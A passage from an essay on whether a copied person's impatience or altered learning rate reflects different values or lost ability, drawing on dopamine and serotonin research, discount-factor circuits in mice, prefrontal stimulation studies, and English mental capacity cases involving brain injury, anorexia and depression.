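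The imbalance also changes with the situation. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, people learned faster from whichever outcome, wins or losses, was more volatile and therefore more informative. This adjustment looks like skill, whereas an imbalance that stayed the same however informative wins and losses were would be harder to explain as good forecasting.

Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, place unequal learning rates among the methods that change what a learner is trying to optimise, as opposed to those that change only how it explores. That classification suits a program whose designer chose the rates to make it cautious. In a person, the same rates might instead reflect a flaw in how the brain estimates averages.

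The three parameters are not always so closely connected. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* found no significant correlation between people's learning rates and how steeply they discounted rewards in the same task, though with about 20 participants it could have missed a moderate one. But changing how a copy learns from bad surprises also changes which gambles it accepts, so our original stipulation that only one parameter differs needs more care for risk and learning.

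### Desire as what drives learning

Some philosophers connect learning to values more directly. Timothy Schroeder argued in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and again with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, in the sense that matters for learning. A father wants his daughter to be happy if the thought or sight of her happiness helps produce the signal that drives his reward-based learning. He will usually also try to make her happy and feel pleased when she is, but Schroeder regards these as common effects of the desire.

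On this theory, the reward r in the learning rule reflects what a person wants, and α is how much the resulting signal changes them. After one payment from the venture that pays $10 every time, the copy with a rate of 0.5 has an estimate of 5. Someone who learns at the original's rate but finds each payment five times as rewarding would also have an estimate of 5. But the copy's estimate levels off at 10, while this person's continues towards 50. The learning rate determines how quickly the estimate approaches a level set by the strength of the desire. The copy therefore wants the money exactly as much as the original does.

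Critics can object that learning seems to be the wrong basis for a theory of desire. A woman whose brain injury has reduced her learning rate to zero could still long to see her children and travel across the country to visit them. If a desire has to change what she learns, she no longer has any desires. A defender could reply that the visit still produces the signal that normally drives learning, even though it no longer has any effect. That reply would save the theory, and it would also make what she wants completely independent of her learning rate.

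Unequal learning rates are harder for Schroeder and Arpaly's theory to classify. In their theory, a desire is always for something in particular, such as money or a daughter's happiness. If someone learned twice as much from bad surprises as from good ones, whatever the surprises were about, the imbalance would look more like a feature of how they learn than a stronger dislike of disappointment. If the imbalance appeared only when they lost money, there would be a better case for saying that they had come to care about money in a different way.

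## What brain circuits and brain stimulation show

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are about behaviour, but neuroscientists can also study the brain directly. If the brain processed a reward's size and its delay separately, we might find the circuit in which the impatient copy differed from the original and check whether that circuit was related to what the copy wanted.

Recordings from animals show both separate and combined signals for reward size and delay. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes an experiment on rodents in which rewards differed in size and delay. In the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps animals act on rewards, a cell's response to size was only weakly related to its response to delay. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain responded to the two together, as though to the reward's overall worth. *Single caudate neurons encode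 temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action* (Hori, Mimura and colleagues, 2021) also reports a combined signal, in single cells in another part of the striatum in macaque monkeys. Their activity reflected a value already discounted for delay.

### One chemical for each parameter

Kenji Doya's 2002 proposal implies a much neater separation. He linked dopamine to the prediction error, serotonin to γ and acetylcholine to α, and suggested that noradrenaline sets how randomly a person chooses. If he was right, too little serotonin would change only an emulation's γ.

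*Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combines 107 placebo-controlled experiments on treatments that altered healthy volunteers' dopamine or serotonin. It reverses the sign of the results for treatments that lowered a chemical, so every figure below describes the effect of raising it. The figures are in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

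| Behaviour | More dopamine | More serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting of rewards for delay or effort | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.35 (−0.67 to −0.02) |
| Learning from reward, or sensitivity to it | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | No clear effect |
| Learning from punishment, or sensitivity to it | No clear effect | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |
| Vigour in pursuing reward | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) | No clear effect |

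The evidence supports Doya's claim about serotonin fairly well. If discounting follows a normal distribution, an effect of −0.35 means the average person with raised serotonin discounts less than about 64 per cent of people on a placebo. For dopamine the figure is only 53 per cent, and even that small effect depends on how we interpret low doses of some drugs, which may have the opposite effect to higher doses. But the interval for serotonin almost reaches zero, so its effect could be very small too.

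The evidence on learning rates is thinner. Dopamine improved learning from reward, as expected from Doya's proposal, but most experiments did not estimate the learning rate itself. Those that did showed no clear pattern for dopamine. In a few studies, serotonin seemed to raise the learning rate for punishments, although Doya had assigned learning rates to acetylcholine. In a study by Cook and colleagues, methylphenidate, which acts on dopamine and noradrenaline, changed how volunteers adjusted their learning rates. Doya did not assign risk its own chemical, and Mkrtchian and colleagues found a link between risk and dopamine only after they excluded outlying studies.

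So one chemical can affect more than one parameter. An emulation with too little serotonin would probably discount more steeply and also learn less from punishment. Mkrtchian and colleagues add that the two chemicals may increase patience in different ways, with dopamine making the benefits of a reward seem larger and serotonin making the downsides of getting it seem smaller. If that is right, one person may wait for the $100 because she wants it more and another because she minds the wait less. Both seem more like changes in what people want than changes in skill.

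### How a circuit can set a discount factor

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found a possible mechanism for γ in mice. Their work builds on a version of the learning rule that handles delayed rewards. At each step, a temporal difference learner compares its new prediction of future reward with the one it had a moment earlier. If V is the earlier prediction, V′ the new one and r any reward that has just arrived, then

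prediction error = r + γV′ − V.

When a mouse smells an odour that usually precedes water, its prediction of reward rises and the prediction error is positive, even though no water has arrived. If the water then fails to come, the prediction falls and the error is negative.

The discount factor, γ, determines the error when the prediction stays the same. Suppose the prediction remains at 10 from one step to the next and no reward arrives. If γ is 1, there is no error. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so the learner lowers the earlier prediction until it reaches 9. The prediction one step before that likewise falls to 8.1. A small, steady negative error therefore makes distant rewards count for less.

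Campbell and colleagues looked for this negative error in the brain. They targeted D1 neurons, cells in the striatum whose activity reflects learned predictions of reward, and gave them a light-sensitive protein so that light from an optic fibre would make them fire. They used seven patterns of light, including steady trains of pulses and rising and falling ramps. The mice had not learned that the light predicted anything, but the light in effect inserted a prediction into the brain. The researchers measured how the dopamine neurons responded.

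The dopamine neurons fired more when a train of pulses began and less when it ended, as expected if they compare successive predictions. During three seconds of steady stimulation, their activity settled below its normal level, and it settled lower when the pulses came faster. The circuit behaved like a temporal difference learner with a discount factor (γ) below 1, because activity would have returned to normal if the circuit responded only to changes.

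This happens because each brief burst of D1 activity has a quick positive effect on the dopamine neurons, then a delayed negative one. During steady stimulation, the positive effect of the latest burst coincides with the negative effects of earlier ones. If the positive and negative effects are equal in total size, they cancel out and γ is 1. The more the negative effect outweighs the positive one, the lower γ is.

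From this balance, Campbell and colleagues estimated a γ of 0.53 per second. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Masset, Tano and colleagues had obtained an average of 0.56 from mice waiting for water, but in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), Margarida Sousa and colleagues obtained about 0.9. At 0.53, a reward two seconds away keeps 28 per cent of its value, and at 0.9 it keeps 81 per cent.

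The circuit also seems to matter outside these artificial conditions. When Campbell and colleagues silenced part of the ventral striatum in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour, the dopamine neurons responded less to the odour and more to the water, as if the water had become a surprise. The neurons' response to unexpected water did not change.

Nobody yet knows how the circuit produces the two phases. Campbell and colleagues suspect that D1 neurons reach the dopamine neurons by two routes with opposite effects. If so, an emulation could include every connection on both routes and still get γ wrong because one route was slightly too strong or too slow. As Mineault explained, wiring maps leave out these strengths and delays.

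The theory also predicts that such an error would take time to show. The copy would begin with the original's predictions, because the error did not change the connections they depend on. But its prediction errors would be slightly too negative, so with each new experience it would lower its predictions for delayed rewards. It might pass every test on its first day and become impatient later. This assumes that the balance in the circuit controls patience. Campbell and colleagues did not test this, as they did not compare the balance in different mice with how willing each mouse was to wait.

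### Many discount factors in one brain

The brain may use many discount factors, so it may be too simple to say that a copying error would change "the" discount factor. Masset and colleagues trained mice to associate four odours with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds, and analysed the responses of 50 dopamine neurons. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay grew. The neurons' estimated discount factors averaged 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The discount factor also seemed to be a property of the individual cell, since neurons with a high one in this task tended to have a high one in a virtual-reality task too (correlation 0.45).

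Each neuron discounted roughly exponentially, but a mixture of exponential discounters can behave hyperbolically, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) showed in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average weight of a reward after a delay t is

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1 / (1 + t),

which is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1. The mathematics is the same as in Sozou's explanation, with neurons in place of possible levels of danger. The hyperbolic copy's k might then not be a property of any cell in its brain. An error could change k by altering how much each neuron contributes to a choice, even if every neuron kept its own γ.

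An earlier experiment on monkeys, by Shunsuke Kobayashi and Wolfram Schultz, had suggested that dopamine neurons themselves discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues think this result came from the method. For a delay of zero, Kobayashi and Schultz gave rewards without warning, and dopamine neurons respond very strongly to surprises. This would have made value seem to drop more steeply over the first moments of delay than it really did.

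The discount factor also varies across the brain. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine in three parts of the striatum in rats. In the dorsolateral part, which deals with the details of movement, the signals reflected only rewards in the very recent past and very near future. In the ventral part, which helps to organise longer stretches of behaviour, they reflected rewards further into the past and future. A computer model whose three sections had time horizons of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds reproduced the main differences. The best-fitting learning rate (α) also differed by region, and was highest in the dorsolateral striatum and lowest in the ventral striatum.

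Mohebi and colleagues give a practical reason why time horizons differ between regions. A bird sings a note well because of a muscle movement a fraction of a second earlier, so its brain would learn the wrong lesson if it credited what the bird did ten seconds before. An animal that hunts has to connect its success to decisions it made much earlier. A short horizon in a circuit for movement therefore makes sense for learning a skill and has little to do with impatience. But it is uncertain which regions have the longer horizons. In Campbell and colleagues' mice, the estimates of γ were if anything closer to 1 in the two dorsal regions than in the ventral one, the reverse of the order in Mohebi and colleagues' rats.

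Different discount factors may let neurons record when a reward will come. If one neuron has a discount factor of 0.3 per second and another has 0.9, a reward of 10 due in one second produces responses of 3 and 9, while a reward of about 33 due in two seconds produces responses of 3 and 27. The first neuron's response is the same for both rewards, so it can't distinguish them alone. But whatever the size of the reward, the first response is a third of the second when the delay is one second and a ninth when it is two, so the two responses together determine both the delay and the size. Masset and colleagues recovered the delays from their recordings in a similar way.

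According to the usual theory, the brain learns only the average of its discounted future rewards and discards information about how large they are and when they come (Sousa 2024, a doctoral thesis). Sousa and colleagues argue that dopamine neurons instead provide a map of possible outcomes across time and magnitude, as their institution, the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), describes it.

If this is right, we shouldn't treat a neuron's γ as a small piece of the animal's impatience. The brain identifies colours by comparing the responses of cells in the eye that are sensitive to different wavelengths, but a cell that responds best to long wavelengths has nothing to do with a liking for red. Similarly, a brain could combine signals from neurons that discount steeply and neurons that discount shallowly to work out that $100 will arrive in thirty days, and then give that fact a lot of weight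 or very little. In Masset and colleagues' computer model, the discounted values don't control behaviour directly. A further network learns what to do with them. The copy's impatience might lie in that network, which these experiments did not examine.

The weight may also depend on the kind of reward. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals learn about several kinds of reward at once, notes that people discount money much more slowly than food or water. We could therefore change how long someone is willing to wait for dinner without changing how they save for old age.

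### From seconds in mice to years in people

The numbers from mice can't apply directly to the choice between $60 today and $100 in thirty days. With a γ of 0.53 per second, $100 due in one minute would be worth less than a trillionth of a cent, and with a γ of 0.9 it would be worth 18 cents. An exponential discounter who valued $100 in thirty days at $76.90, as the original does, would need a γ of about 0.9999999 per second. A mixture of neurons doesn't solve the problem, because the hyperbolic formula with a k of 1 per second would still make $100 in thirty days worth less than a hundredth of a cent.

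People must therefore handle long delays in some other way. Thinking about next month's payment might immediately produce a signal of value, so the brain would never have to carry a prediction across the thirty days. The circuit's discount factor would then apply to the seconds around the thought, and something else would determine how attractive the payment seemed.

Some evidence links the neurons' discounting to behaviour, at least over short delays. Kobayashi and Schultz found that the responses of a monkey's dopamine neurons declined with delay at a rate similar to the discounting in its choices. But Masset and colleagues found no correlation between the discount factors of a mouse's neurons and how its licking in anticipation of water changed with the delay. This is a weak test, because licking is not a choice between two rewards. In people, drugs that alter serotonin seem to affect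 choices about delayed rewards, but they act on much of the brain, so we can't tell from their effects which circuit is responsible.

The experiments on mice show that ordinary brain tissue can contain something that works like a discount factor. Researchers have had to study people to find out what makes a person take the $60.

### A dispute about the prefrontal cortex

In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front and side of the brain that is important for self-control. Volunteers then chose smaller, immediate payments over larger, later ones more often, but their ratings of how attractive the same payments were did not change. Figner and colleagues concluded that the region acts after a person has valued the options, by helping them choose the one they value more.

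On this interpretation, the pulses temporarily reduced volunteers' ability to hold out for the later payment, though they still found it as attractive as before. If the copy's prefrontal cortex had the same weakness, the copy would have the original's values but less self-control.

Hare, Hakimi and Rangel (2014), in *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*, argue that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex affects the valuation itself. They scanned the brains of 27 people who made 216 choices between $25 that day and $25 to $54 after a delay of 7 to 200 days. The left dorsolateral region was more active when people chose to wait, even after the researchers allowed for how much each person valued the delayed sum. At those moments, it also seemed to have a stronger influence on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead that many studies link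 to how much people value things. The researchers could predict whether a person discounted more or less steeply than average from the activity of the two regions and the connections between them, with 71 per cent accuracy compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

They propose that the ventromedial region always registers simple attractions, such as money now, but gives full weight to more abstract ones, such as money next month, only when the dorsolateral region intervenes. They suggest that the ratings didn't change because the dorsolateral region intervenes when people choose but not when they rate.

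This evidence is less direct than Figner and colleagues', because brain scans show which activity accompanies a choice, not what causes it. Hare and colleagues also did not find the value signal they expected in the ventromedial region when they first analysed the whole group. They found it after assuming that people judge each offer relative to the option they usually choose, which would make the signal run in opposite directions in people who usually wait and people who usually don't. That assumption may well be correct, but they adopted it only after seeing the data.

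The original effect is also uncertain. Ballard, Aydogan and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect*, applied magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral region in 27 people. For small sums, they found no increase in impatience in their main analysis, but a small increase in an analysis closer to that of Figner and colleagues. The results also did not differ between left and right stimulation, whereas Figner and colleagues had found an effect only on the left.

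The pulses did affect choices about large sums. People normally discount $2,000 less steeply than $20, and stimulation reduced this difference in 26 of the 27 participants. Their choices did not become more random, so the pulses hadn't just confused them. Ballard and colleagues infer that large sums prompt people to use more self-control and that the pulses prevented it. They reject the alternative explanation, that people value large sums differently, because they assume that stimulating this region doesn't affect valuation. Hare and colleagues dispute that assumption, so the experiment can't decide between the two explanations.

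Even a clear result in favour of Hare and colleagues would not show that the pulses changed what people cared about. In their account, the dorsolateral region makes the ventromedial one weigh each option "according to the current goals". If this fails, the person values the $60 too highly by the standard of goals they still have. On that account, a change in valuation can be a failure of ability, as when someone overvalues a house because he forgot to look at the roof. Hare and colleagues also admit that their experiment couldn't distinguish people who were unable to wait from people who had good reason to take the money at once, such as being short of cash.

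### Patients with brain damage

Studies of people with brain damage can show which abilities a normal discount rate requires. Donna Kwan, Carl Craver and colleagues found that people with amnesia who could not imagine detailed events in their own futures could still discount delayed money much as other people do. These patients kept an ordinary discount rate despite having lost many memories of their past, unlike the copy in our puzzle, which keeps its memories but acquires a different rate.

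Their patience is hard to explain with Gabaix and Laibson's theory that impatience comes from noise in how we picture the future. If people valued a later payment by imagining what it would do for them, someone who could imagine almost nothing should barely distinguish $100 next month from any other future reward, and should be extremely impatient. A defender could reply that these patients know in general terms what money is good for and don't need to picture a particular occasion. But most of us could probably judge a cash payment that way too, in which case noise in our mental pictures would explain less of our impatience.

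Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has a different effect. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* (Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues, 2021) compared 12 patients with this damage to 41 healthy people of similar age. Both groups made hypothetical choices about small sums (€80 or $100) and large ones (€1,500 or $2,000), with delays of up to ten years. The healthy participants discounted the large sums less steeply than the small ones, while the patients discounted both at about the same rate. The patients were more impatient than the healthy participants about large sums but not, in this study, about small ones.

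A general increase in impatience should have affected the small sums as well as the large ones. Ciaramelli and colleagues suggest instead that the patients had trouble registering how much more a large reward was worth, so it didn't prompt the self-control it normally would. A researcher who had offered only large sums would have concluded that the patients' k was too high. If the copy takes the $60, we should therefore check how it responds to the amount of money before we attribute the choice to how it treats time.

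Patients with this damage also have difficulty imagining their futures, so Ciaramelli and colleagues expected that prompts to do so would not help them. Before some choices, participants saw a reminder of a personal event that might happen at the time of the later payment, and imagined it. The reminders made both the patients and the healthy participants more willing to wait. The increase was smaller in the patients, at 0.17 against 0.26 on a scale where 1 means no discounting, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were too few patients to conclude that the reminders worked equally well for both groups, and the data favour equal effects over unequal ones by only about 1.4 to 1. With the reminders, the patients' choices also became less consistent than the healthy participants'.

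Such reminders do not reliably help people with amnesia. Ciaramelli and colleagues think the reminders helped their own patients because those patients could still imagine a detailed scene once prompted, while people with severe amnesia can't. If so, imagining the future makes people more patient, and merely mentioning it isn't enough. But as with the woman who pictured her retirement, we can't tell whether people who imagine the future foresee it better or care about it more.

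### Whether a separate mechanism rules out a value

If neuroscientists found a circuit in the human brain that controlled only patience, that would not show that patience is a setting separate from the person's values, because a desire can have its own mechanism too. *Reward Bases* describes a model in which an animal learns separately how much salt, water or food to expect, and its brain multiplies each expectation by a weight that depends on its needs. The weight for salt is negative when the body has too much salt and positive when it has too little. Raising this weight would make the animal want salt more, without changing what it knows about salt or any other part of the model.

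The weight the copy gives to a reward thirty days away could be like this. If we found its mechanism, we would know that the weight can change while memories, knowledge and other desires stay the same. That would support the puzzle's assumption that only one parameter differs, but we still wouldn't know whether that parameter is a value.

A mechanism's function is better evidence than its location. In temporal difference learning, the discount factor γ and the learning rate α both affect predictions, and a brain might control them with separate circuits. In a stable world, changing α affects how soon the learner reaches the same average prediction. The learner reaches a different prediction if we change γ, because it is then estimating a different total. A prediction made with a γ of 0.53 is therefore not a poor estimate of the total for a γ of 0.9. For this reason, γ seems more like part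 of the standard of success than α does.

But we saw that engineers sometimes give a program one discount factor and judge it by another. Evolution may have produced a similar mismatch in the mouse. A low γ in its striatum might help it learn quickly which odour comes before water, even if the mouse would do better with more patience when deciding where to look for food. Examining the circuit would reveal the discount factor the mouse learns with, but not necessarily how much the mouse cares about the future.

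Brain evidence would be most useful if it revealed a conflict inside the copy. Suppose the copy's brain valued the $100 above the $60 until the moment of choice, and the copy then took the $60 because a signal from its prefrontal cortex was too weak. That would be a good reason to say that the copy wanted the $100 but lacked the self-control to wait for it. If its brain valued the $60 more from the beginning, we could not tell from the scan alone whether the copy cared less about next month or had failed to give next month the weight that its own goals required. We would have to find out what those goals were, partly by asking the copy whether it wanted to become more patient.

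## How clinicians judge apathy, impulsivity and the ability to decide

In 2006 a car knocked down Amy Verlander, a 21-year-old woman in London, and the head injury left her impulsive. When a doctor asked her about money won in a competition, she said she would take it straight away, and she would not consider whether she needed it yet or whether to wait for a much larger sum. *Traumatic Brain Injury with Personality Change* (Whiting, 2019) quotes the doctor's opinion that she understood the issues but couldn't weigh the consequences. The copy that takes $60 today makes much the same choice, so by this doctor's reasoning it lacks an ability.

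### Using and weighing information

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, uses "capacity" narrowly, to mean the ability to make a particular decision. People lack capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Somebody else then decides in their best interests. The official guidance, the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, stresses that people have a right to make unwise decisions.

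This test roughly separates abilities from values. Weighing considerations is an ability, but how much weight each one gets is up to the person. A steep discount rate should therefore not count against someone who has thought about the future and prefers the present. In one of the Code's examples, Paul receives compensation for a severe head injury and plans to spend it on luxury homes, holiday villas and chauffeured cars. A court appoints someone else to manage most of the money because Paul doesn't understand what the compensation is for or how buying luxuries now could affect his care later. If he had understood this and still wanted the villas, the court would have needed a different reason to appoint someone.

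The Code says that some people with serious brain damage may decide on impulse regardless of what they know. It treats this as a possible failure to weigh information, but doesn't explain why it is an inability. Whiting finds an explanation in interviews by Gareth Owen and colleagues with people who had brain injuries. Some knew about their problems but couldn't use that knowledge when they needed it. One described their trouble with their temper while losing it with another patient. Others acted on a chance to spend or drink without stopping to consider it, or lacked the emotions that normally alert people to what matters.

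A brain injury can therefore leave someone able to consider the risks of spending but less bothered by them than before, and that person keeps the legal right to decide how to spend. If the injury leaves someone unable to consider the risks at all, they may lose control of their money. Both people may make the same purchase, so Whiting warns assessors not to infer incapacity from a change of personality and a few bad decisions.

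Experts found Verlander's capacity hard to judge. vLex's *Verlander v Rahman* (2011) reproduces an early judgment in her claim against the driver. At that time, all the experts agreed that she was too impulsive to manage a large award of damages, but two psychiatrists disagreed about whether she could conduct the lawsuit, and each thought the question was close. By 2012 the defendant's expert thought she could manage money, but wanted a trust to protect her from herself.

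The judge rejected this opinion, according to *Verlander v Rahman*, a case summary by the London barristers at 39 Essex Chambers. Verlander had already spent a lot on gambling and online games, and she said she would probably "blow" any cash she could get at. The judge accepted that a trust whose only purpose was to stop her spending would suggest that she couldn't manage her money. The barristers agreed with the result but thought that parts of the reasoning seemed to confuse making an unwise decision with being unable to make one. The judge and the expert both expected her to spend the money badly, and disagreed only about whether this showed that she was unable to manage it.

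### Two drinkers

Courts need more than a dangerous choice to find incapacity. In *RB v Brighton and Hove City Council*, a man who had been an alcoholic before an accident damaged his frontal lobes wanted to leave his care home and drink again. His lawyers argued that a decision to drink is "visceral" and that people don't weigh it up. McGuire and Davies, barristers who represented the council, report in *Using, weighing and drinking* that the Court of Appeal held that his decisions did require weighing and that he was unable to weigh the risks. RB had liked drinking before the injury, so the court was not treating his wish to drink as a new value caused by the injury.

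A woman known as Ms X had anorexia and drank in a way that threatened to hasten her death. 39 Essex Chambers' *Table of Anorexia Cases* (2024) reports that two doctors agreed she could weigh up her drinking, because it responded to events and she seemed to choose when to drink. They did not think she could do the same with her eating disorder, and the court found that she lacked legal capacity to decide about its treatment, but held that forcible feeding would not be in her best interests. The doctors' test resembles the one that distinguished Bob's caution from a misreading of the odds, since both depend on how behaviour changes when circumstances or information change.

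An interview may not reveal that someone fails to weigh information when making decisions. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) discusses people with frontal damage who can describe a sensible course of action and do well on tests but can't manage everyday life. *LM v NHS Sussex Integrated Care Board* (39 Essex Chambers, 2025) describes a case in which two experts concluded that such a man, LM, could decide where to live. The judge rejected their evidence because LM didn't appreciate how much support he needed. A copy of a person that professed everything the original did could pass an interview in the same way, so we would have to watch how it lived. But acting against a stated plan might not show a failure to weigh, because the person may have just told assessors what they wanted to hear.

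### Impulsive people without an injury

Many people with healthy brains are impulsive too. Whiting doubts that a shopper carried away by a desire to buy can always step back and deliberate. The Act doesn't take away such people's control of their money, because it applies only when the inability results from an impairment of the mind or brain. But that impairment may just be the inability itself, or the same mechanism may make injured and uninjured people impulsive. The law would then treat two people differently because of how they became impulsive, which doesn't show whether their impulsiveness is a value or a lack of ability.

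The order of the questions also matters, because an assessor who starts with the diagnosis may more easily mistake an odd preference for a symptom. Under the Code, assessors should look for an impairment first and then ask whether it prevents a decision. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2025) explains that courts now ask first whether the person can decide, and only then look for the cause. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* notes that the government has not updated the Code since 2007.

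Some diagnoses don't settle whether a person has an impairment. Ayre, Owen and Moran (2017), in *Mental capacity and borderline personality disorder*, say that clinicians apply the Mental Capacity Act inconsistently to people with this condition, which involves intense and unstable emotions. They suspect that clinicians are confused about how to classify personality disorders and overlook how strong emotion can interfere with weighing information.

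Whiting also asks why the law should respect only choices that people are able to weigh, since some people value spontaneity. This is a good defence of someone who likes living that way, but a weaker one of someone who acts on every impulse and wishes she could stop. Some of Owen's patients seemed to regret their decisions.

### Values that seem to come from an illness

People with anorexia can often reason well about their treatment and still refuse it. Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21. Most did well on a standard test of the ability to decide, but some ranked being thin above staying alive. They also spoke of the illness as part of who they were. Tan and colleagues suggested that such "pathological values" could undermine a patient's competence even when the patient's reasoning was sound.

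*Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* draws on this research to list several ways in which anorexia may impair competence. Some patients adopt values that come from the illness, some wish to recover but can't choose to, and some choose to recover but can't act on the choice. The last two are failures of ability by the patient's own standards. In the first case, the patient may be acting effectively on what she cares about, so any impairment of her competence must lie in the value itself or where it came from.

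Not every refusal reflects such a value. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that patients often say clearly that they don't want to die but may not see death as imminent. *First, do no harm* describes others who can list the risks but don't apply them to themselves. A patient who is sure that she won't starve has misjudged a danger rather than put thinness above life, so we can explain why she refuses food without calling her values pathological.

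If a clinician concludes that a patient prefers thinness to life, it is hard to object without judging the preference itself. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the criticism that some assessments are circular, because assessors presume that patients lack capacity from the fact that they have anorexia. *The ability to value* proposes asking whether patients are able to value things, so that clinicians needn't decide which values are correct. Many patients want very much to be thin and also want to live, and the proposal is meant to help with such conflicts. But healthy people also have conflicting values, so a conflict alone doesn't show that someone is unable to decide.

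Clinicians disagree about how common incapacity is. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues, in which clinicians judged that 46 of 70 women with anorexia had full mental capacity. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) surveyed doctors who treat eating disorders. In Japan, 23 per cent thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions, compared with 32 per cent in Britain and 35 per cent in the United States. Doctors who thought this put more emphasis on "psychopathological values".

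Clinicians' judgements about choice also depend on how severe the illness is. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 69 per cent of respondents agreed that patients with mild anorexia were choosing their behaviour, while 59 per cent thought that patients with severe anorexia were not. Forty per cent believed that mildly ill patients could reason properly about treatment, but only 8 per cent believed this of severely ill patients. Severe illness may well reduce self-control, and starvation affects the brain. But the psychiatrists may also have found it harder to accept a choice as the patient's own when it was more likely to kill her.

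### Understanding a risk without caring about it

Carl Elliott, a bioethicist, argued in 1997 that severely depressed people may understand the risks of a medical experiment, see that the risks apply to them, and still not care. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) sets out his reasoning. Elliott thought patients can give valid consent only if we can hold them accountable for it. To be accountable, they must make a decision that reflects their true self and have at least a minimal concern for their own welfare. Severe depression can prevent both without affecting what they know.

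For Elliott, the problem is what the patient cares about. Hindmarch and colleagues reply that "appreciation", one of the abilities in the standard American model, may be broad enough to include minimal concern for oneself. The existing test would then cover Elliott's patients, but only by counting a kind of caring as an ability. Hindmarch and colleagues also ask how lacking this concern differs from low self-esteem, which is common and doesn't by itself deprive anyone of the right to decide. *Protecting subjects and fostering research*, a reply to Elliott, adds that Elliott sometimes seems to forget how widely depression varies in severity.

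A healthy volunteer may also accept great danger because she cares far more about curing a disease than about her own safety. Elliott could answer that her choice reflects her true self and the depressed patient's doesn't. His argument would then depend on telling a true self from a false one, which is harder than checking whether someone understands a consent form.

Tests have not established how often depression prevents people from deciding. Hindmarch and colleagues describe an American study in which 22 of 92 depressed inpatients had impaired understanding, appreciation or reasoning. In a British study, clinicians using a structured interview judged that 31 per cent of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity to decide about treatment. German doctors relying on their own experience judged only one of 35 patients incapable, although the proportion based on test scores was as high as 20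 per cent with some cut-offs.

### Lost interest and lost initiative

Apathy can occur without depression. The psychiatrist Robert Marin defined it around 1990 as diminished motivation that isn't due to reduced consciousness, intellectual impairment or emotional distress. But motivation is hard to measure, so clinicians now prefer to define apathy by what people do, according to *Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*. The 2018 criteria require that goal-directed activity has fallen from the patient's own earlier level for at least four weeks, in at least two of three areas: behaviour and thought, emotion, and social interaction.

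In 2021, an expert group revised the criteria for diagnosing apathy in people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment. The criteria require symptoms in at least two of three areas: diminished initiative, diminished interest and diminished emotional expression (*Distinguishing apathy from depression*). A patient with little initiative and a flat manner can therefore qualify while still interested in things, as can one with no interest and a flat manner who still starts tasks. The criteria cover both the loss of caring and the loss of the means to act on it, so clinicians can't tell from the diagnosis alone which has occurred.

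Some patients have clearly lost the ability to act on their goals. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with adynamia, a lack of drive, who talk about their goals and know what they want to do but can't get started, though they may act if someone prompts them. We might suspect a similar problem if the copy made detailed plans for its old age but never opened a savings account.

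The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described a more extreme syndrome, the loss of psychic self-activation. It often follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that include the striatum. Patients do and say almost nothing on their own, yet they can act and answer when someone prompts them. Some perform normally on tests of thinking. *Revisiting Apathy in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that in 2006 Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois classed this failure of "auto-activation" as one of three types of apathy. The other two have emotional and cognitive causes.

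Laplane's patients may have lost some of their old values as well as the ability to start activities on their own. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* lists mental emptiness and a loss of interest in once-loved activities among the symptoms. A patient who plays cards well when asked has kept the ability to play, and perhaps a willingness to oblige, but we can't infer that he still cares about cards.

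*Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* reports an experiment on people with frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front of the brain. Researchers left each participant in a room stocked with that person's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music, but the patients still explored less than expected. This result presents the same difficulty, because the patients may have lost interest in these things, or they may still have wanted them but been unable to act.

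### A man who couldn't be bothered

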